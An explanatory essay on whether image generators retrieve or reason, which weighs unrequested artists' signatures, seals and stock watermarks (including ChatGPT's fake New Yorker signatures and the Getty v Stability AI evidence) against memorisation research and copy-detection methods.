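# Do image models reason or retrieve? The evidence from unrequested signatures, seals and watermarks

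## How image generators work, and what would count as retrieval or reasoning

In 2026, a ChatGPT user generated a magazine-style cartoon that had the signature "BLOPER" in its bottom corner. Brendan Loper, the *New Yorker* cartoonist who signs that way, had nothing to do with it (Landymore, 2026, *ChatGPT Caught Putting Signatures of Real Cartoonists on AI-Generated Comics*).

An image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written request, the prompt. Generators sometimes add an artist's signature, a red seal or a stock agency's watermark that neither the prompt nor the picture's purpose calls for. Such an addition is an *unrequested mark*. Some people take these marks as proof that the programs only retrieve pieces of their training data. Others reply that if cartoons in a certain style are usually signed, a program that adds a signature has correctly completed a learned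 pattern, which leaves open whether it can reason. Both views depend on assumptions about how the programs work.

### Diffusion models

*Guess the Unified Model* (Cekinmez, Mitsuhashi and colleagues, 2026) traces the field from generative adversarial networks to diffusion models and, recently, to unified models that handle language and images together. In a generative adversarial network, one network makes pictures and another is trained to tell them from real ones.

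A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Its training begins at the other end. The developers take an image with its caption and add a little noise, then a little more, until nothing of the picture remains. *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (2024) gives one such step as

q(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) = N(xₜ ; √(1 − βₜ) xₜ₋₁ , βₜ I)

In words: shrink every pixel value slightly, by the factor √(1 − βₜ), and add Gaussian noise with variance βₜ, a small number that the developers fix in advance for each step t. Sums of Gaussian noise are Gaussian too, so nobody has to go through the steps one at a time. The picture after t steps is

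xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

where x₀ is the clean image, ε is a single draw of noise and ᾱₜ is the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t. With ᾱₜ near 1 the picture is almost intact. With ᾱₜ near 0 it is static.

The *denoiser* is the network that learns. It takes the noisy picture, the step number and the caption, and estimates the clean image (or the noise, which is equivalent, since each determines the other). Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error of that estimate over many images and all levels of noise. The average of the possible clean images gives the smallest squared error, so under heavy noise the best estimate for the corner of a cartoon is a faint smear, the average of all the signatures and blank corners that might be there. As the noise decreases, the estimate sharpens into a particular signature or a blank corner.

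To make a new picture, the system starts with pure noise and the user's prompt. The denoiser estimates a clean image, the sampler moves part of the way towards it, and these two steps repeat, often dozens of times. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. Many systems, including the open model in *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), work on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder converts to pixels at the end.

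The sampler uses only the prompt, the noise and the weights, and has no access to the training images. Retrieval from a diffusion model therefore has to mean that the weights have kept enough of a particular training image to reproduce it, whereas a search engine looks up a stored copy.

### Autoregressive models

An *autoregressive* image model works more like a language model. It treats a picture as a sequence of tokens, codes that typically each stand for a small patch, and produces them one after another. By the chain rule of probability,

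p(image | caption) = p(z₁ | caption) × p(z₂ | z₁, caption) × … × p(zₙ | z₁ … zₙ₋₁, caption)

where z₁ to zₙ are the tokens. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the token that really came next. To generate, the system draws a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it and moves on. If the order runs from top left to bottom right, a signature in the bottom corner comes nearly last, when almost the whole cartoon is there to condition on. A diffusion model works on the whole canvas at once. For the argument about signatures this difference is probably smaller than it looks, because either kind of model can learn which marks go with which pictures.

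OpenAI (2025) describes its older DALL·E as a diffusion model and GPT-4o's image generator, which became ChatGPT's default in March 2025, as an autoregressive model. It is less clear whether GPT-4o's generator also ends with a diffusion stage. One sample picture in OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) shows a whiteboard diagram that runs from tokens through a transformer and a diffusion stage to pixels, but this is at most a hint. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, guessed at a similar arrangement, in which the diffusion model starts from the output of an autoregressive first pass instead of random noise. heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* compares the method to Parti, a Google model from 2022, but cautions that its analysis rests on assumptions and observations.

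### Planner and renderer

Image generators in 2026 often use more than one network to turn a prompt into an image. In these systems, a *planner* interprets the request in words and a *renderer* produces the pixels. *AgentWeave* (2026), a paper about running such systems efficiently, describes one workflow. A language model expands the user's short prompt into a fuller description. A second language model call breaks this description into a scene plan with objects, regions and layout. A diffusion model then draws the image.

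Image generators differ in how much planning they include. Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) say in *VoT* that current systems typically pair a text encoder with a diffusion decoder, so the prompt's meaning acts directly on the noise, with no readable plan in between. Their own system, from ByteDance, first uses a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images) to produce a string of tokens that stand for objects and layout. *Generation Navigator* (2026) notes that prompt-rewriting methods mainly operate before generation, and adds a stage that acts again once there is an image to examine. The thinking mode described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) uses reasoning and tools, including web search, in making the image. A planner with web search can retrieve in the literal sense, by looking something up, regardless of what the renderer's weights contain.

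Suppose a user asks such a system for a cartoon for a colleague's retirement card, and it comes back with a stranger's signature. The planner may have written "signed in the lower right" into the description. The plan may not have mentioned signatures, and the renderer filled the corner the way cartoon corners usually look. Or the plan may have included "no signature" and the renderer drew one anyway. The card looks the same in every case, but a signature the planner asked for is evidence about the planner, while one that contradicts the plan is evidence about the renderer and counts somewhat in the planner's favour. Older systems drew elephants when users had asked for none, which Interconnects attributes to a similar mismatch between prompt rewriting and the generator.

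So the answer to "does the image model reason?" can differ between the planner and the renderer. These two parts are sometimes hard to separate. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as embedded "natively, deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o. In that case, one network may do both jobs, and an outsider has no written plan to inspect.

### What the training rewards

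OpenAI says in its 2025 announcement that it trained its models on "the joint distribution of online images and text". A joint distribution gives the probability of each image together with each text. Fixing the text gives p(image | caption), the probability of each possible image given that caption. The training objective rewards a model for matching this distribution and does not measure whether any element of the picture is useful.

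An invented example makes the consequence plain. Say the training data hold 1,000 cartoons in one magazine's style, 900 of them carry a signature, and no caption mentions signatures. Let q be the share of its own cartoons that a model signs. Counting only the choice between a signature and a blank corner, the usual loss for an autoregressive model is

loss(q) = −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.9, where it comes to about 0.33. A model that signed half its cartoons would score 0.69, and a model that signed one in a hundred, which is closer to what the buyer of a retirement card wants, would score 4.15. A perfect learner signs about 90% of its cartoons, and by its objective this is no error. If 300 of the 900 signatures belong to one prolific artist, then about 30% of the learner's cartoons will carry that artist's name, though the artist drew none of them. A diffusion model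 has a different loss, but an ideal one samples from the same distribution and so arrives at the same figures. ("Perfect" here means right about cartoons of this kind in general. A model that matched those 1,000 files and nothing else could only reproduce them.)

People who caption cartoons probably seldom mention the signature, so a prompt that doesn't mention one resembles the captions of signed cartoons. The user would still reasonably call an unrequested signature a mistake, because a caption describes an existing picture, whereas a prompt asks for a new one for a purpose it often leaves out.

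Real generators depart from the ideal, and some of the departures push signatures above their natural rate. Diffusion systems commonly use *guidance*, a sampling method that exaggerates whatever sets images with this caption apart from images in general. Roughly, it favours an image in proportion to

p(image) × [p(image | caption) / p(image)]ʷ

where w = 1 means no exaggeration. To extend the invented example, let 10% of all training images have signatures, against 90% in the magazine's style, and treat the signature as the only thing that varies. At w = 2 the share of cartoons with a signature rises from 90% to 99.9%. Actual samplers follow the formula only approximately. Even so, a generator could sign more often than the cartoonists did without having copied any one of them.

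Training after the main run (OpenAI mentions "aggressive post-training") can raise or lower the rate of stray signatures. The rate should fall if the people or programs that score the outputs dislike such signatures, but it might well rise if they prefer pictures that look authentic.

Cekinmez and colleagues found direct evidence that generators also have visual habits of their own. They gave the same prompts to five open models and trained a classifier to identify which model made each image. With 25,000 training images per model, the classifier was right 99.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a separate run with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, it was still right 96.6% of the time, so fine texture cannot be the whole explanation. Models that had learned the same data perfectly would be impossible to tell apart, but these five were presumably trained on different data, so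 the result does not show that any of them failed to match the distribution of its own training data. Still, it is a reason not to expect generators to produce signatures at the same rate as they appear in images on the web.

### Three explanations and what they predict

*Retrieval* reproduces content that an investigator can trace to one training image or a small group of them. *Pattern completion* produces what usually goes with the prompt in the training data, without copying any particular image. *Task inference* means working out what the picture is for and including or leaving out elements accordingly. A single picture can involve all three. For example, a planner might infer the task, while the renderer might copy one corner of the scene from a training image and fill in the rest by pattern completion.

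Retrieval, pattern completion and task inference predict different signatures. Under retrieval, the signature should belong to a real artist and closely match the one on a particular drawing, down to the slant and the gaps between letters. Other parts of that drawing may appear near it. Under pattern completion, prolific artists' names should appear more often than minor artists' because they are more common in the training data, and some signatures should be blends or scrawls that belong to nobody. Under task inference, an artist's name should appear only where the picture needs one, so it should be absent from a retirement card but present in a scene of a forger finishing a canvas.

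A real and legible name is weaker evidence for retrieval than it seems. Someone who has published hundreds of cartoons has put nearly the same signature on all of them, so a model can learn its shape as it learns the shape of a stop sign, without drawing on any single cartoon. To establish retrieval, an investigator would have to show that the mark matches the signature on one or a few drawings better than it matches the artist's signatures in general. If the training data contains only a handful of the artist's pictures, the two explanations are hard to tell apart, and it matters less whether we call the result retrieval.

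Retrieval predicts that signatures will appear when a prompt is close to the captions of certain training images, perhaps ones that occur many times in the data, and disappear when the wording is less similar. Pattern completion predicts that the rate of signatures will depend on the genre, and be high for magazine cartoons and ink paintings but low for passport photographs. Task inference predicts that the rate will change with the image's purpose, even within the same genre.

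When the stated purpose gives the signature no function, task inference predicts that it will disappear. Retrieval doesn't predict this, unless the new wording happens to lead the model away from the source. Pattern completion is harder to distinguish from task inference, because captions also contain words about purpose. Pictures captioned "clip art" or "blank template" presumably have no signatures, so a model that only completes patterns will omit the signature when it meets those words and will appear to have understood the job. A fair test needs purposes that captions seldom or never mention. If the signature disappears for those too, and returns when an equally unusual purpose requires it, the result is harder to explain by pattern completion.

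The distinction between retrieval and reasoning is useful as long as the two explanations make different predictions about new cases, and for signatures they do. A sceptic can always stretch "retrieval" to cover both by arguing that inferring a purpose is also a learned regularity, only a more abstract one, which may be true of people as well.

### Kinds of memorisation

Researchers who look for retrieval usually call it memorisation, and they classify it by how much of a training image the model reproduces. *Verbatim memorisation* means copying a whole training image. *Template memorisation* means copying a layout that many near-duplicate images share, such as a product photograph that a shop reuses with different patterns on the product. *Local memorisation* means copying only one region of an image.

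*Finding NeMo* (2024) separates verbatim from template cases using SSCD, a *copy-detection score*. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the score measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as a perfect match. For each of 500 prompts known to trigger memorisation, the researchers compared ten generated images with the original training image. They called the prompt verbatim if the highest score was above 0.7 and template otherwise, so template is partly a catch-all. They sorted 16 prompts by eye because the original image was no longer available. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) still uses the distinction. Its scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open diffusion model, averaged 0.79 on verbatim cases and 0.43 on template cases. Part of that gap may exist because the score itself is used to sort the cases.

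Template memorisation is close to pattern completion. Reproducing a layout is retrieval if the near-duplicates that share it are copies of one picture, but if they are thousands of pictures by different people, the shared layout is hard to tell from a convention.

Local memorization, where a model copies only part of an image, matters most for signatures, and similarity scores for the whole image are bad at detecting it. *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* shows that SSCD, one such score, fails in these cases because differences in the parts the model did not copy affect the result. A signature may cover a hundredth of a cartoon, so a generator could copy it exactly from one drawing, put it under an entirely new scene, and get a low similarity score.

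### Two senses of "reasoning"

"Reasoning" can mean a process in which intermediate steps cause the output. It can also mean behaviour in which the output tracks the relevant reasons in new cases. A system can have either without the other, but people switch between the two senses without noticing.

Suppose a planner writes that a retirement card needs no signature, and the renderer adds one anyway. The plan looks like reasoning, but it had no effect on the signature. Now suppose a renderer with no written plan leaves signatures off whenever they are useless, even for purposes that its training data never paired with such pictures. That behaviour counts as reasoning, although nobody has yet identified any reasoning steps behind it.

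Every denoising step in a diffusion model is an intermediate step that helps to cause the picture, so on a loose reading of the process sense, all diffusion models reason. That reading doesn't help distinguish reasoning from retrieval. For the question about signatures, the relevant steps are those that carry information about what the picture is for. The object and layout tokens of Sun and colleagues are at least candidates, since a researcher could in principle edit them and check whether the image changes to match.

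Evidence about a model's behaviour may not be evidence about its internal process, or the reverse. Prompts that describe unfamiliar situations test behaviour, so a good result leaves the mechanism unknown. To learn about the process, a researcher has to delete or alter a step and check whether the picture changes as expected. Copy detection shows whether an output came from a particular image. A high score for a region counts against reasoning as the explanation of that region, while a low score is compatible with both pattern completion and task inference. A stray signature is behavioural evidence that the finished picture did not fit its purpose in one respect. Without the plan, a researcher cannot tell whether the planner or the renderer caused the error.

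## Signatures, seals and watermarks nobody asked for: the observed cases

The "BLOPER" cartoon was a tribute to the singer Dolly Parton and the actor Tim Curry, who both died in August 2026. It shows them entering heaven arm in arm, with Curry in costume from *The Rocky Horror Picture Show*. A fan of Parton's made it with ChatGPT and posted it on Facebook, where it drew tens of thousands of likes, shares and comments. The fan had asked for "a New Yorker-style cartoon", according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT keeps signing fake New Yorker cartoons with real artists' names* (2026). Loper first heard about the cartoon from his twin brother, and then strangers began writing to ask whether he had drawn it.

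### The Nieman Lab investigation

Andrew Deck published the fullest account of these signatures on 5 October 2026 at Nieman Lab, a site that covers journalism. He documented more than 15 *New Yorker* cartoonists whose signatures ChatGPT had put on cartoons they did not draw. Some examples came from online forums, where people had posted dozens of images signed as Harry Bliss, Emily Flake, Joe Dator, Pat Byrnes, Peter Vey or Jason Adam Katzenstein. Others came from Deck's own tests. The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists’ Styles* (2026) quotes a passage from Deck's article that lists George Booth, Liza Donnelly, Ellis Rosen and Saul Steinberg, who died in 1999, among the names in those tests.

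The tests are better evidence than the forum posts. People post a generated cartoon because something about it is striking, such as a famous name in the corner. Deck was also looking for signatures, but requested the pictures before anyone knew what would be on them.

The Parton tribute is almost certainly not a copy of a whole training image. The two deaths fell in the same month and the cartoon spread soon afterwards, whereas training data are usually months old by the time a model is in use. ChatGPT could still have copied part of an image, such as the signature, or a layout, since the *New Yorker* has printed many cartoons about arriving in heaven. Nieman Lab also found some of ChatGPT's cartoons suspiciously close to published ones in content as well as style, but it judged this by eye.

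The number of artists also matters. One memorised drawing could explain one stray signature, but to explain more than 15 artists' names by retrieval, we have to suppose that the model memorised the corner of at least one drawing by each artist and attached it to a new scene. A large network could memorise that much. But a single learned tendency to sign cartoons, plus some knowledge of what cartoonists' signatures look like, would also explain the names.

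OpenAI declined to explain how its models came to produce the signatures. Condé Nast, which owns *The New Yorker*, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024 whose terms are not public. A spokesperson for the magazine told Nieman Lab that it had never let any developer train a language model on its cartoons. The models may instead have learned from copies outside the magazine's archive. Deck points out that blogs and social media regularly circulate cartoons without a proper licence or their original context, so the signature may be the only remaining sign of who drew them. This reposting could also put many copies of a popular cartoon into a training set scraped from the web.

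Loper describes the signature as a "certificate of authenticity", meant only for Loper's own work. If the system had worked out the purpose of a fan's tribute, it would have had good reason to leave the signature off. Loper already assumed that AI companies were harvesting the cartoons, but told Nieman Lab that the forged name "felt very much like a violation of my personhood".

After Nieman Lab contacted OpenAI, ChatGPT began warning users who asked for *New Yorker*-style cartoons that the prompt "may violate our guardrails concerning similarity to third-party content". The wording comes from The A.V. Club's *AI has come for comics on stage and in The New Yorker*, which treats it as OpenAI's reply to Nieman Lab and adds that the company has done nothing. TechSpot describes a warning to users, which fits the wording better. When Deck's article came out, ChatGPT was still signing some generic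 cartoons with the names of real *New Yorker* cartoonists.

This last detail is probably the most informative. A user who asks for a *New Yorker*-style cartoon has arguably asked for a signature, since signatures are part of the style. That argument doesn't apply to a request for a generic cartoon, which also lacks the words that would most obviously lead the model to the captions of *New Yorker* drawings. The names appeared anyway, which suggests that the model associates them with single-panel cartoons as a genre, as we would expect from pattern completion.

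However, the renderer may not have received the user's exact words. Suppose someone asks for a funny drawing of a dentist, the guardrail finds nothing wrong with the request, and the planner then expands it into a description that mentions the *New Yorker*. The renderer would then be responding to the magazine's name. To rule this out, a researcher would need the expanded prompt, which a screenshot of the finished cartoon doesn't include.

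### Lensa and the "vector art" watermarks

Complaints about stray signatures date back to at least late 2022, when the phone app Lensa became popular for turning selfies into painted portraits using Stable Diffusion. Artists noticed a smear of letter-like strokes near the bottom edge of some portraits. They took these for the mangled remains of real signatures from paintings that the model had copied.

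That reading is correct only if the smear is what remains of a particular signature, and an illegible smear doesn't identify one. A model trained on thousands of paintings signed with different names could produce the same strokes without drawing on any single signature.

Users of Stable Diffusion also found a more legible mark. Prompts containing "vector art" could produce pictures with the watermark of iStock, a stock library owned by Getty Images. The watermark probably came from the training data. Stability AI, which developed the model, trained it on images and captions from the web. iStock offers many vector files, which are drawings that can be scaled to any size, and its web pages caption each picture in the "alt text", the description attached to an image. If a good share of the training pictures with "vector" in the caption also had "iStock" across the middle, the model would probably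 have learned the watermark as part of what vector art looks like.

### The watermark evidence in *Getty Images v Stability AI*

The most detailed public examination of watermarks on generated images is *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), which Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decided in the High Court in London on 4 November 2025. Getty had dropped much of its case by then. It accepted that it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom, and Stability had blocked the prompts behind the pictures that Getty alleged were infringing copies. Among the remaining claims was one for trade mark infringement, which required Getty to show that each version of Stable Diffusion had produced at least one output in the UK with each of the marks at issue, Getty's and iStock's.

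Stability conceded more about v1.x, the family released in August 2022, than about later versions. For v1.x, it conceded that the incidence of watermarks was "non-trivial". They had appeared with prompts that Getty designed to produce them and "sporadically" with other prompts. (Stability's barrister later explained that this referred to the whole world and not to users in the UK.) For the later versions, it agreed that Getty's experiments had shown that someone could "push" the models into producing watermarks, but it called the experiments contrived and said they had failed on the two versions from 2023, SD XL and v1.6.

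According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Stability described Getty's prompts as "wilful contrivance" and argued that real users would want to avoid watermarks. This argument has some force in trade mark law, which is concerned with what customers see, but much less as a point about the model. A contrived prompt can't produce a Getty watermark from a network that never learned one, so the experiments are good evidence of what the weights contain but poor evidence of how often an ordinary user would see the watermark.

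The court's findings were narrow. Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025), another law firm's summary, reports that the judge found the iStock mark on certain v1.x outputs identical to the registered trade mark. Getty could not show that the Getty Images mark in real-world outputs was identical to its registered mark, because of visual artefacts and altered lettering, and the claim based on identical marks failed entirely for v2.x. Getty also had a claim based on similar marks, and Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* (2025) reports that the judge found only one instance of an infringing Getty watermark. Stability trained the versions on different datasets as well as filtering the data differently, so the decline from v1.x to v1.6 cannot be attributed to better filters alone.

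The statements agreed by the two sides' technical experts are more useful than the verdict on the question of retrieval. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion generates what appears to be a Getty watermark, "albeit often distorted", because some of its training images had that watermark. The likelihood depends at least on how often the watermark appears in the training data and on the prompt. Some prompts often produce a watermark, while others are unlikely to produce one.

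They also explained why a watermark can appear on a new picture. If the model had been trained on many copies of a single watermarked image, it would have memorised the whole image. To learn the watermark separately, it probably had to be trained on a diverse set of images with different captions, where the watermark stayed the same while the pictures under it varied.

The experts call this memorisation, and in a sense it is, because the model has learned the shape of a particular logo. But it learned the logo from thousands of unrelated photographs, so the mark can't be traced to any one of them. Adding it to a new photograph of the same sort is pattern completion, not retrieval from a particular picture. People who cite the Getty case as proof that generators paste together pieces of stored images are claiming roughly the opposite of what the experts describe.

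An image that a model has memorised whole usually has a caption, and someone who knows the caption has a good chance of getting the image back. A watermark appears in the training data with many different captions, so it isn't tied to any one of them. The experts thought this might make it harder to find a prompt that produces the watermark, although they were not sure whether watermarks or whole images are harder to generate overall. If a model learned a mark this way, we should expect the mark to appear sporadically across a range of loosely related prompts. The real signatures on ChatGPT's generic cartoons seem to follow this pattern.

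### Why filters did not remove the watermarks

Apparently no one tried to remove watermarked images from the training data for v1.1, the first version. For v1.2, the developers resumed training on data from which a filter had removed every image estimated to be at least 50% likely to have a watermark. Watermarks still appeared, as Professor Brox, one of the experts, accepted in cross-examination. The experts agreed that even the best filter misses some watermarked images.

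An imperfect filter can still leave thousands of watermarked images in the training data. In a hypothetical set of a million images with "vector" in the caption, 100,000 (10%) have a watermark. A filter that catches 95% of the marked images, and removes nothing else, leaves 5,000 of them among 905,000 images, or about 0.55%. A model that matched this data would put the watermark on roughly one vector drawing in 180 instead of one in ten, but it would still have 5,000 examples from which to learn the logo. The experts cited a 2023 paper by Carlini and colleagues that found memorisation of whole images with between 200 and 3,000 duplicates, though the experts could not say whether the same numbers apply to watermarks.

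Filtering can make a mark much rarer without making it less legible when it does appear. The phrase "resumed training" suggests another reason the watermarks survived. If v1.2 started from the weights of a model already trained on unfiltered images, it may have learned to reproduce the watermark before filtering began.

### Red seals, and a diagram that appeared twice

The red seal on Chinese and Japanese paintings serves partly as a signature. People mention finding such seals on generated ink paintings, but few cases are documented. Nobody seems to have collected examples, read them and looked up their owners, as Deck did for cartoonists, so it is unclear how often generated seals are legible or whether any belong to real people.

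Seals could give a sharper test than signatures. The painter stamps the work, and later owners may add their own seals, sometimes many. A carved seal leaves nearly the same impression every time, so a generated seal that matches a real one points to the seal's owner but not to any particular painting. But if a generated landscape had the same four collectors' seals as a known scroll, in the same places, that would be strong evidence that the model had retrieved that scroll, since hardly any other painting would share the arrangement. A lone red square filled with strokes that form no character would suggest that the model has learned little more than where seals go and what colour they are.

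A Duke University account from February 2026 describes two AI products that produced the same watermarked diagram. If the match was close, this is better evidence for a common source than any signature on a new cartoon. Two systems that each completed a pattern might both add a watermark, but they would be unlikely to put every box and arrow in the same place.

Both models may have memorised the same training image. The two products might also run on the same underlying model, in which case their outputs are not independent evidence. Or one or both might have found the diagram by searching the web and then shown or traced it, in which case we would learn nothing about the renderer's weights. To decide between these explanations, one could repeat the request with search turned off and check which company's model each product uses.

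### Real, invented and garbled marks

Some of the cartoons in Deck's tests bore the names of cartoonists who do not seem to exist. These names are evidence against the view that ChatGPT simply copies its signatures from stored drawings, since there would be no drawing to copy an invented name from. They are what we would expect from a model that has learned that cartoons have a short name in a corner and fills in a plausible one. However, a cartoonist whom a reporter can't find may still exist, and an apparently invented name might be a misspelt real one. A planner could also have made up a name and written it into the description. That would still not be retrieval, but the language model would have invented the name, not the renderer.

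Since we need pattern completion to explain the invented names, it is simpler to suppose that it also produces many of the real ones. Names that were common in the training data would come out intact, while rarer ones would be blended. The invented names don't prove this, because the same model could copy Loper's signature from one drawing and make up another signature.

Real names are ambiguous evidence because, as noted earlier, a model can learn the shape of a signature from an artist who signs hundreds of cartoons. The Daily Cartoonist prints ChatGPT's version of Pat Byrnes's signature above a genuine one. Comparing the two can show that the model has learned roughly what Byrnes's signature looks like, but not whether it copied a particular cartoon. Comparing ChatGPT's version with many genuine signatures might show that, because no two handwritten signatures are quite alike. The same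 method can't identify the source of an iStock watermark. Thousands of images carry the same logo, so even a perfect copy could have come from any of them.

The fame of the names is weak evidence for pattern completion, which predicts that prolific artists will appear most often. The cartoonists on Deck's list are mostly well established, but those are also the cartoonists readers recognise. If ChatGPT signed a cartoon with the name of someone who had sold the magazine two drawings, most people would take it for an invented name or not notice it.

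Garbled marks, like those in the Lensa portraits, are the weakest evidence. They fit pattern completion well, because a mixture of many signatures is illegible. But image models in 2022 garbled nearly all text, including words spelled out in the prompt, so a model that had memorised one signature exactly might still have drawn it badly. The distorted Getty watermarks came from a single fixed logo, which shows that garbling doesn't imply an average over many different names.

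In 2022 the typical stray signature was a smear, and in 2026 it is "BLOPER" in clear capitals. This change seems at least as likely to come from models learning to spell as from models copying more. If so, the same tendency to sign pictures that used to produce scribbles now produces names that people can look up.

### Marks that come from the user's own image

All of this assumes that the mark came from the model's training, but many systems also accept a reference image, which is a simpler source. If someone uploads a signed cartoon and asks for a new one in the same style, the signature can be copied along with the line work. Researchers on style transfer, which applies one picture's style to a different subject, call it *content leakage* when parts of the style image's subject matter appear in the result. A company logo in an uploaded photograph can similarly survive an edit.

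A signature copied from a reference image can be traced to a single picture, but that picture was part of the input, so the copy is not evidence that the weights had memorised anything. It may be evidence of poor task inference if the user wanted only the style and the system failed to separate it from the name. This depends on the request, since someone who asks for a brighter background in an advertisement presumably wants to keep the logo.

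We can more or less exclude this source for some of the cases. Lensa's users uploaded selfies, which don't have painters' signatures on them. The Parton fan reportedly made a request in words, but we have only a quoted phrase from it, not the full conversation, and ChatGPT can use pictures from earlier turns. Readers of forum posts usually have only the poster's word for what the system was given. A system with web search may also fetch a reference image that the user never sees.

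### Missing denominators

"More than 15 cartoonists" is a count of names and "dozens of images" is a count of posts, so neither gives a rate. Suppose ChatGPT draws a million magazine-style cartoons in a month. If it puts a real cartoonist's name on one in 10,000, there will be 100 signed cartoons, enough for users to fill a forum thread. If it does this on half of them, there will be 500,000, but users might still post only a few dozen because the signatures would no longer seem remarkable. The same thread could therefore result from rates that differ by a factor of 5,000.

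If image models add signatures by pattern completion, signatures should be common in genres that artists usually sign. A rate of one in 10,000 would need another explanation, perhaps that later training taught the model to leave signatures off and it occasionally fails to do so.

The Getty trial did not establish how often watermarks appear. Stability complained that Getty had made no case based on the statistical probability of a watermark. Getty replied that it did not need one, because Stability had not argued that the marks were too rare to matter. The experts agreed that a precise figure would be difficult to get, because prompts influence the result in complicated ways and because it would require evaluating many images for each of a very large number of representative prompts.

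A rough figure for one kind of request takes much less work. A researcher could fix the prompt in advance, generate 300 cartoons in fresh conversations and keep every one. If none had a signature, the true rate would probably be below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of getting 300 unsigned cartoons in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result would hold only for that prompt and the version of ChatGPT running that week.

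## Comparing outputs with the training images

Counting signed cartoons would show how often ChatGPT adds a name, but finding out where the name came from requires comparing the picture with the model's training images. Researchers have made such comparisons since 2022, mostly of whole images. They have mostly studied Stable Diffusion because it was trained on LAION, a public collection of web images and captions that anyone can search.

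### How a copy-detection score works

Comparing pixels one by one is a poor way to find copies. A line drawing shifted by ten pixels differs from the original along every line, while two unrelated photographs of blue sky hardly differ. Researchers usually rely on copy-detection scores instead. They find the training image that scores highest against the output, and count the output as a copy if that score is above a threshold.

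The usual score is again SSCD, short for self-supervised copy detection, which compares the lists of numbers that a neural network makes from two pictures. Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, built it at Meta to recognise harmful pictures that people upload again. In training, they made two altered versions of each image in a batch by cropping, flipping, blurring or recolouring it, or by putting text or emoji on top. For a version i and its twin j, the main loss is

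loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ / τ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of the two lists (1 if they point in the same direction), the sum runs over all the other versions in the batch, and τ is a constant, 0.05. The loss is small when an image is much closer to its twin than to anything else. A second term pushes each list away from its nearest neighbour among the other pictures, so that two different photographs of grass don't end up side by side.

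Researchers disagree about the threshold. Many use 0.5, while *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) counts a prompt as memorised only if at least one of 20 outputs scores above 0.7 against the paired training image. Neither threshold means much without knowing how unrelated pictures score. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large open dataset, shows pairs of different images that share a template and score above 0.9. Subtracting a baseline from each score helps. Pizzi and colleagues, for instance, can subtract the picture's average similarity to its nearest neighbours in a pool of background images, which lowers scores most for pictures that resemble many others.

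A whole-image score can still miss a small copied mark. Pizzi and colleagues shrink each image until its shorter side is 288 pixels, so a signature that spans a tenth of a square cartoon's width ends up about 29 pixels wide. They warn that their method has trouble with copies that fill only a small part of a picture.

Training makes this worse, because a network that has to match a picture to the same picture with words on top learns to disregard the words. MONET uses SSCD partly because it still recognises an image after someone has added a watermark. This helps with removing duplicates but makes SSCD poorly suited to finding copied marks, since it matches the same scene with and without a signature but doesn't match two different scenes with the same signature.

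### Two searches of Stable Diffusion

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, began with small models that they could check completely. They trained diffusion models on 300 and on 3,000 photographs of celebrities and compared them with an existing model trained on the full set of about 30,000. The 300-image model mostly made copies, and the 3,000-image model occasionally did. The full-set model's outputs were on average no closer to their nearest training photograph than the training photographs were to their own nearest neighbours in the set.

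They then gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the captions of 9,000 random LAION images and looked for matches among 12 million training images. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, had a similarity score above 0.5, and many of these showed obvious copying. None of the 9,000 outputs matched the image its caption came from. The true rate of copying for these captions is probably higher, since the 12 million images were less than 0.6% of the training data. Ordinary users might see less copying, because captions from the training set can contain phrases that lead the model to reproduce a particular image.

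One such phrase was "Canvas Wall Art Print". When the researchers added it to a description of some wall art, one particular sofa from LAION appeared in about 20% of the pictures. This is a useful comparison for signatures because the model copied one element exactly and put it in a scene with new art on the wall.

Somepalli and colleagues also explained why whole-image distances handle such mixtures badly. Suppose an output takes its car from one photograph and its tree from another. By the triangle inequality,

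d(car photo, tree photo) ≤ d(output, car photo) + d(output, tree photo)

so the output can be close to both photographs only if they are close to each other, and two unrelated photographs aren't. A cartoon with its clouds from one drawing and its signature from another would have the same problem. As a partial remedy, they split each list of numbers into chunks, compared the chunks separately and kept the best match.

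Soon afterwards, Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues applied a stricter standard in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), counting only near-identical copies. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures for each, 175 million in all. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical despite different starting noise, they flagged the caption and compared the picture with the training image. This yielded 94 near-exact copies, and inspection by eye brought the total to 109. That is about three in every 10,000 captions, from a sample chosen to make copying likely.

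The method compares two outputs by cutting each into 16 tiles and taking the distance between the worst-matching pair. This stops a shared grey background from passing as a copy. It would also miss a copied signature if the scene above it changed each time, because the other 15 tiles would differ.

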